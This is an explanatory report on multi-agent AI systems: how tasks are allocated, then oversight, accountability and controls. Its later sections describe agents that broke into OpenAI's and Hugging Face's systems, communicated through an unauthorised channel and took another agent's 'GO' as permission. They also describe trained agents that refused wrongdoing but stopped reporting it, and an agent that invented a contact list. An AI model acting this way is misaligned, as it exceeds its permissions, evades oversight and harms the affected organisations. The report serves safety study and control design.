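The system ran for a week and peaked at about 1,000 changes an hour. It produced a browser that mostly worked, but Cursor didn't intend it for use outside the company.

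Cursor's evidence comes from engineering experience, not a controlled trial. The team tried the designs one after another and changed the prompts and software along the way. The final design benefited from what the team had learned from the earlier ones, but nobody went back to give the shared-file design the same improvements.

A later system suggests that the shared file failed partly because of how Cursor built it. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol choose their own tasks without a supervisor. They add their claims to a shared record, which requires no lock, and resolve overlapping claims by direct message. Each agent works on a private copy of the program and merges its changes after testing them.

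The agents had six hours to rebuild large existing programs without internet access. On five such programs, one agent passed an average of 19.3% of the tests, eight agents passed 20.7% and 128 agents passed 28.8%. On one of the five, the document converter pandoc, 1,024 agents passed 55.1%, compared with 33.9% for a single agent.

The larger teams had the same number of hours but far more computing power, so the results don't show that they used it efficiently. Zhan and colleagues also don't report a comparison with a supervisor using the same model. But the results do show that self-allocation doesn't have to collapse at 20 agents.

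### Why the results seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies use the same words for different arrangements. Dochkina's coordinator assigns every role once and never sees the results, so it is more like Cursor's fixed plan, which Cursor also abandoned, than a supervisor that reassigns tasks as work proceeds. The supervisor in Kim and colleagues' centralised team can read the results and try again, and Cursor's planners do this continuously.

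Dochkina and Cursor found a similar pattern. Agents did badly when they all chose for themselves with little knowledge of each other's work. They did better when one agent made a plan for everyone, and better still when each new decision could take finished work into account. The next agent in line makes that decision in Dochkina's best protocol, while a planner makes it in Cursor's final design. No experiment has directly tested whether it matters which of them decides.

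How useful a supervisor can be also depends on the task. Agents can research parts of a financial question separately, so a supervisor has work to assign. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before, so a supervisor can only add messages. A browser has many parts that must work together through years of further changes, which is a reason to make someone responsible for the whole. Gao and colleagues found the same dependence on the task within a single benchmark when they tested supervisors.

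How much later agents can see depends on the size of the team. If each of *n* agents reads everything the earlier ones wrote, they read

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

outputs in total. This is 120 for Dochkina's 16 agents but 124,750 for 500 agents. Cursor's workers see the current program instead, and only the planners read the reports. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) blames unlimited reading for the poor returns that others have found in large teams. In its own system, agents cite the messages they find useful, which helps others decide what to read, and performance continued to improve up to 128 agents.

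A single agent avoids the problem as long as everything fits into its context window. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* discusses an argument by Tran and Kiela that, given the same number of reasoning tokens, agents that pass each other summaries can't use information more efficiently than one agent that has all of it. This helps explain why single agents do so well on short benchmarks, but it applies less to a browser with over a million lines of code.

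Finally, the three projects measured success differently. Kim and colleagues counted completed tasks, so a check that caught one more mistake could help only if the budget allowed it. Cursor wanted as much useful work per hour as possible, and the same kind of check held up hundreds of workers. In Dochkina's experiment, a judge reading a business plan would notice a missing section but might not notice that the plan wouldn't work.

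Differences in what the studies measured also explain why their findings on team size disagree. Kim et al. estimate that beyond three or four agents, a fixed computing budget leaves each agent too little for reasoning, because the number of turns grows faster than the team. Cursor and Zhan et al. instead added computing power with each agent. A large team can therefore help meet a deadline even though it can be a poor use of a fixed budget.

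These explanations fit the results but were proposed afterwards. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nobody has yet validated rules for matching an arrangement to a task in long software projects, where tests are expensive and agents' changes conflict. A company planning such a project would have to compare arrangements on its own code, starting with a single agent given the same budget as the multi-agent arrangements.

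## Oversight and responsibility when work is divided

An arrangement that completes more tasks may still be harder for people to supervise. Supervisors have to notice when something is going wrong, step in before it does damage, and find out afterwards who was responsible. The difficulty depends on how widely the designer has spread goals and control among the agents.

### How exposure to failure grows

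In the 2025 report, Reid and colleagues rate how exposed their four typical settings are to six kinds of failure.

| Failure | Single agent | Supervisor with specialised workers | Collaborative swarm | Distributed task force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures: an error spreads and grows | High | High | High | High |
| Communication failures: agents misread or lose information, or talk in circles | – | High | High | High |
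| Monoculture collapse: agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs | – | High | High | High |
| Conformity bias: agents reinforce each other's errors | – | Some | High | High |
| Deficient theory of mind: agents wrongly assume what others know or want | – | Some | High | High |
| Mixed motives: agents harm the whole by pursuing their own objectives | – | Some | Some | High |

Going from a supervisor to a swarm disperses control, and the ratings for conformity and for wrong assumptions about other agents both rise. A supervisor with ten workers has ten lines of communication, and only the supervisor has to keep track of what everyone knows. If all eleven agents talk to one another, there are 55 lines, and each agent has to keep track of ten others and can be swayed by any of them. Going from a swarm to a task force also disperses the goals, which raises the rating for mixed motives.

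Some of these failures are also hard for a person to spot. When agents reinforce each other's errors, the overseer receives a unanimous answer, which looks more trustworthy than a disputed one.

The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, so a setting with six high ratings is not necessarily twice as risky as one with three. They are most useful for deciding what to check first.

### What a worker can judge

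Reid and colleagues list limited perspective among the causes of failure in groups. Each agent sees only part of the task, which affects oversight as well as performance because the agent can't tell whether the whole task is mistaken or harmful.

Suppose a company is about to sell a heater. One worker summarises laboratory tests in which some of the heaters overheated, another writes the advertisement and a third books the lorries. The worker with the test results doesn't know that the heater is about to go on sale, and the other two don't know about the tests. All three might refuse an openly harmful request, but none of their tasks looks harmful on its own. Only the supervisor can put the facts together, and if it doesn't, no worker knows enough to correct it.

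Showing the workers more would help, but it conflicts with protecting private information. Reid and colleagues (2026) suggest giving agents only the information they are authorised to pass on. They cite tests in which models summarising meetings between several parties leaked private details about 40% of the time, despite explicit instructions not to. A designer can ease the conflict by stating the purpose of the work in every brief and leaving out the private details. The advertising worker could then ask, without seeing anyone's personal data, whether the heater had passed its safety tests.

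Agents that share the whole goal and each other's files are better placed to recognise the danger, but they may put the group's success ahead of warning anyone outside it. Even an agent that recognises a problem and refuses to take part may not tell the people in charge.

### Avalon-M1: refusing without reporting

Zarov and colleagues looked for this pattern in Avalon-M1-Mini, the model they trained with one reward for the whole team. They ran three scenarios 30 times at each of ten points in training, from step 50 to step 200.

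In the takeover scenario, the agents could revoke a human committee's control. In the safety scenario, engineers would lose a bonus unless they signed a falsified report on a product that could catch fire. In the cyberattack scenario, agents working for the researchers pressed the others to join an attack that would help them pass a test. In every scenario, the agents could report what was happening to someone outside the group.

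| Scenario | Refusal throughout training | Outsiders the agents could tell | Reported at step 50 | Lowest rate | Reported at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | No agent took control in 300 runs | An inspector-general or the committee | 100% of runs | 7% or less | 7% or less |
| Doctored safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused to sign | The regulator | 68% of engineers | 36% | 53% |
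| Cyberattack | No agent took part | The evaluations team | 77% of runs | 0% | 0% |

Refusal was therefore nearly universal, but reporting fell early and stayed low in two of the three scenarios. In the safety scenario, it returned to 68% by step 190, and Zarov and colleagues found no significant change over training as a whole. The low point in that scenario was less serious than it looks, because the figures count individual engineers and a regulator needs only one report. If three engineers each had an independent 36% chance of reporting, the regulator would receive at least one report 74% of the time.

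The agents usually recognized reporting as an option. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in at least 97% of runs up to training step 180, although by then almost none did so. At step 200, that share dropped to 70%. The last three points in training are not fully comparable with the rest because a different version of the model applied the pressure.

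Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting outsiders. But they did not train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, so they can't rule out that reinforcement learning in general, rather than the shared reward, caused the decline. They cite research in which single agents also reported wrongdoing less often when their tasks were more complex or when they had alternatives to reporting.

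The researchers' other games make loyalty to the group a doubtful explanation. In one, eight agents chose between hunting a stag, which earned more but succeeded only if at least six joined in, and hunting a hare, which guaranteed four tokens. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% during training, as agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed reward. Greater loyalty should have made them more willing to rely on each other. Training may instead have taught them to favour actions that earned rewards within the task, and reporting never earned any.

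These scenarios tested only agents that could see what was wrong, not workers who each saw a fragment, so they can't show whether a shared goal makes a group safer or less safe than a supervisor with workers. They do show that a company can't assume an agent that refuses would also warn someone.

### Agents that formed a group by themselves

The scenarios draw on a real incident described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). During security tests in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into some of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents had separate tasks and were supposed to work alone, but they found an unauthorised way to exchange messages.

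The agents then divided the work among themselves. Some looked for weaknesses in software, some searched for login details and others handled communication. Some dropped their own tasks and worked on whatever would help the group. One wrote, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

They also accepted orders from each other. One agent hesitated over an action it considered unauthorised. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent took this as permission and carried on. Other agents refused to join the group, and some argued against particular actions. According to Zarov and colleagues, no agent alerted a human.

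These agents had separate goals but still communicated without authorisation. OpenAI believes this began as a habit carried over from training in which agents were allowed to work together. The difficulty of the tasks probably contributed too, since 93% of the tasks they discussed were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

Responsibility was also divided among people. One team at OpenAI had noticed some of the messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the agents' message board or its significance. The company's monitoring of agents' reasoning did not cover these tests. The company later estimated that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has since set clearer rules about which team must respond to a warning and who can stop a run.

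### Tracing responsibility

A list of assigned tasks would have shown these agents working separately throughout the incident. To find out what happened, an investigator needs records of agents' actions as well as their assignments.

The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues distinguishes which agent caused an outcome from which person or organisation authorised that agent to act. The cause may be hard to find because records are missing, or because they are so long that the decisive step is easy to miss. Better record-keeping helps in both cases. Sometimes no step is decisive because many reasonable actions combined to do the harm, and then only the agents as a group can be said to have caused it.

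How tasks were allocated affects which records matter. Suppose a company sends its customers a price list with last year's prices on it.

Under *static allocation*, the investigator can start from the plan. If the plan assigned the price check to agent B and B skipped it, B caused the error. If the plan included no price check, the designer is at fault. The company therefore needs to keep the version of the plan that was in force, a record of who approved it, and a log of each agent's actions and results. It should also log any exceptions, such as another agent taking over after B crashed.

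Under a *supervisor*, B may have received only the brief "check the list" and thought it meant the layout. The investigator needs the exact brief, the information the supervisor had when writing it, the permissions it gave B and the report B returned. The log should also show every reassignment. The supervisor's summary is not enough, because its brief may be the source of the error. Reid and colleagues also suggest logging how each agent interpreted what it received, which would expose the misunderstanding here.

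When agents choose their own tasks, the price check may go unclaimed. Every agent's log could then be free of mistakes. To explain the error, the investigator needs the history of the task list: which tasks were open, which agents could see them, and when agents claimed, finished or dropped them. The investigator also needs the agents' messages, since an agent may have promised to do the check without claiming it.

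A simulation by Zarov and colleagues shows how a group can leave a job undone even after choosing someone to do it. A crew of eight was running out of air, and two had to leave for the rest to survive. At the last checkpoint, in 2 of 30 runs, the crew drew lots but most of those chosen declined to go. They and the group kept deferring to each other until the air ran out. A record of the draw would identify who was supposed to leave, but the draw didn't oblige them to go.

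Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which people are accountable, rather than relying on finding one guilty agent afterwards. With a fixed plan, this could be the person who approved it. With a supervisor, it could be the person who deployed the supervisor and set its permissions. With self-allocation, someone should answer for the task list, including the tasks that no agent takes.

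All three arrangements also need reliable identities. Ten copies of one model should have ten different identifiers, or no one can tell from the log which copy acted. Each identifier should be linked to a named owner. An agent breaks this link if it uses a shared account or works for several people without recording whose request it is carrying out.

### Controls inside one organisation

When one organisation runs all the agents in a system, it can apply controls to the whole system. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues offers a range of controls because the right choice depends on the cost and on how much harm a failure could do. Much of the evidence it cites shows that a problem exists, and less of it measures how well a control works.

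*Structured handoffs* replace free text with a form that has required fields. In one of the report's examples, an office assistant asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney without giving the departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. With a form, the empty fields would prompt it to ask. But a form can't catch a wrong entry that looks plausible.

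Another control is to check the final result against the user's original request, as Cemri and colleagues did when they improved ChatDev. This also makes up for some of what workers can't see, provided the checker has the whole request. A company that uses a supervisor or a fixed plan should also check the plan before work begins. Reid and colleagues cite a study of planner, executor and critic agents in which a flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

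Using different models for different agents can make their mistakes less alike, but the benefit is limited. The report cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

The report also describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and a Claude agent created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Using different models did not prevent this mistake, but a label on the file showing which agent had made it, and from what evidence, might have done so.

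Controls on *authority* limit what agents can ask each other to do. A supervisor should pass on only the permissions a task requires, and software should check authorisation again before each sensitive action. A message from another agent, such as the "GO" in the July incident, would then carry no authority of its own. Shutting down a supervisor should also shut down its workers, and every agent should have a time limit in case the shutdown signal fails. Reid and colleagues base several of these measures on established security guidance rather than experiments with teams of agents.

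### Keeping human review meaningful

Logs and approval steps help only if people have time to use them. At ten seconds each, the 2.7 million messages about the Navier–Stokes problem would take one person 7,500 hours to read.

Approval requests can overwhelm reviewers in the same way. If 20 agents each ask for approval six times an hour, a single reviewer has 30 seconds for each request. Giving each request two minutes would take four reviewers. If automatic rules could safely handle the three-quarters of requests that are minor and reversible, one reviewer could spend two minutes on each of the rest.

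Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing or pausing the agents when requests exceed it. Overloaded reviewers may come to trust the agents too readily and approve requests by reflex. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent, remove its access to tools and undo its actions. Reserving some decisions for people helps them keep the skills they need to judge the decisions agents make.

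Under self-allocation, a reviewer also needs to see the whole group, because the reasons for a decision may lie in several agents' records. The report suggests a diagram of how information flows between agents, and tools for searching and summarising their logs. Summaries save time, but a reviewer should be able to open the original records.

A company can test whether review works by adding known errors to the requests reviewers see. Suppose reviewers catch 18 of 20 such errors when they have plenty of time and 11 of 20 at their normal workload. The difference suggests that they miss errors more because of their workload than because they lack skill.

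Reid and colleagues propose testing the agents as a group, starting with a few in a closed environment and adding more as confidence grows. Testers can then introduce faults, such as a missing worker, a delayed reply or two contradictory results, and see whether the group contains the damage. The researchers acknowledge that such simulations still differ widely from real use, partly because agents adapt to each other over time and partly because the same starting point can lead to different results.
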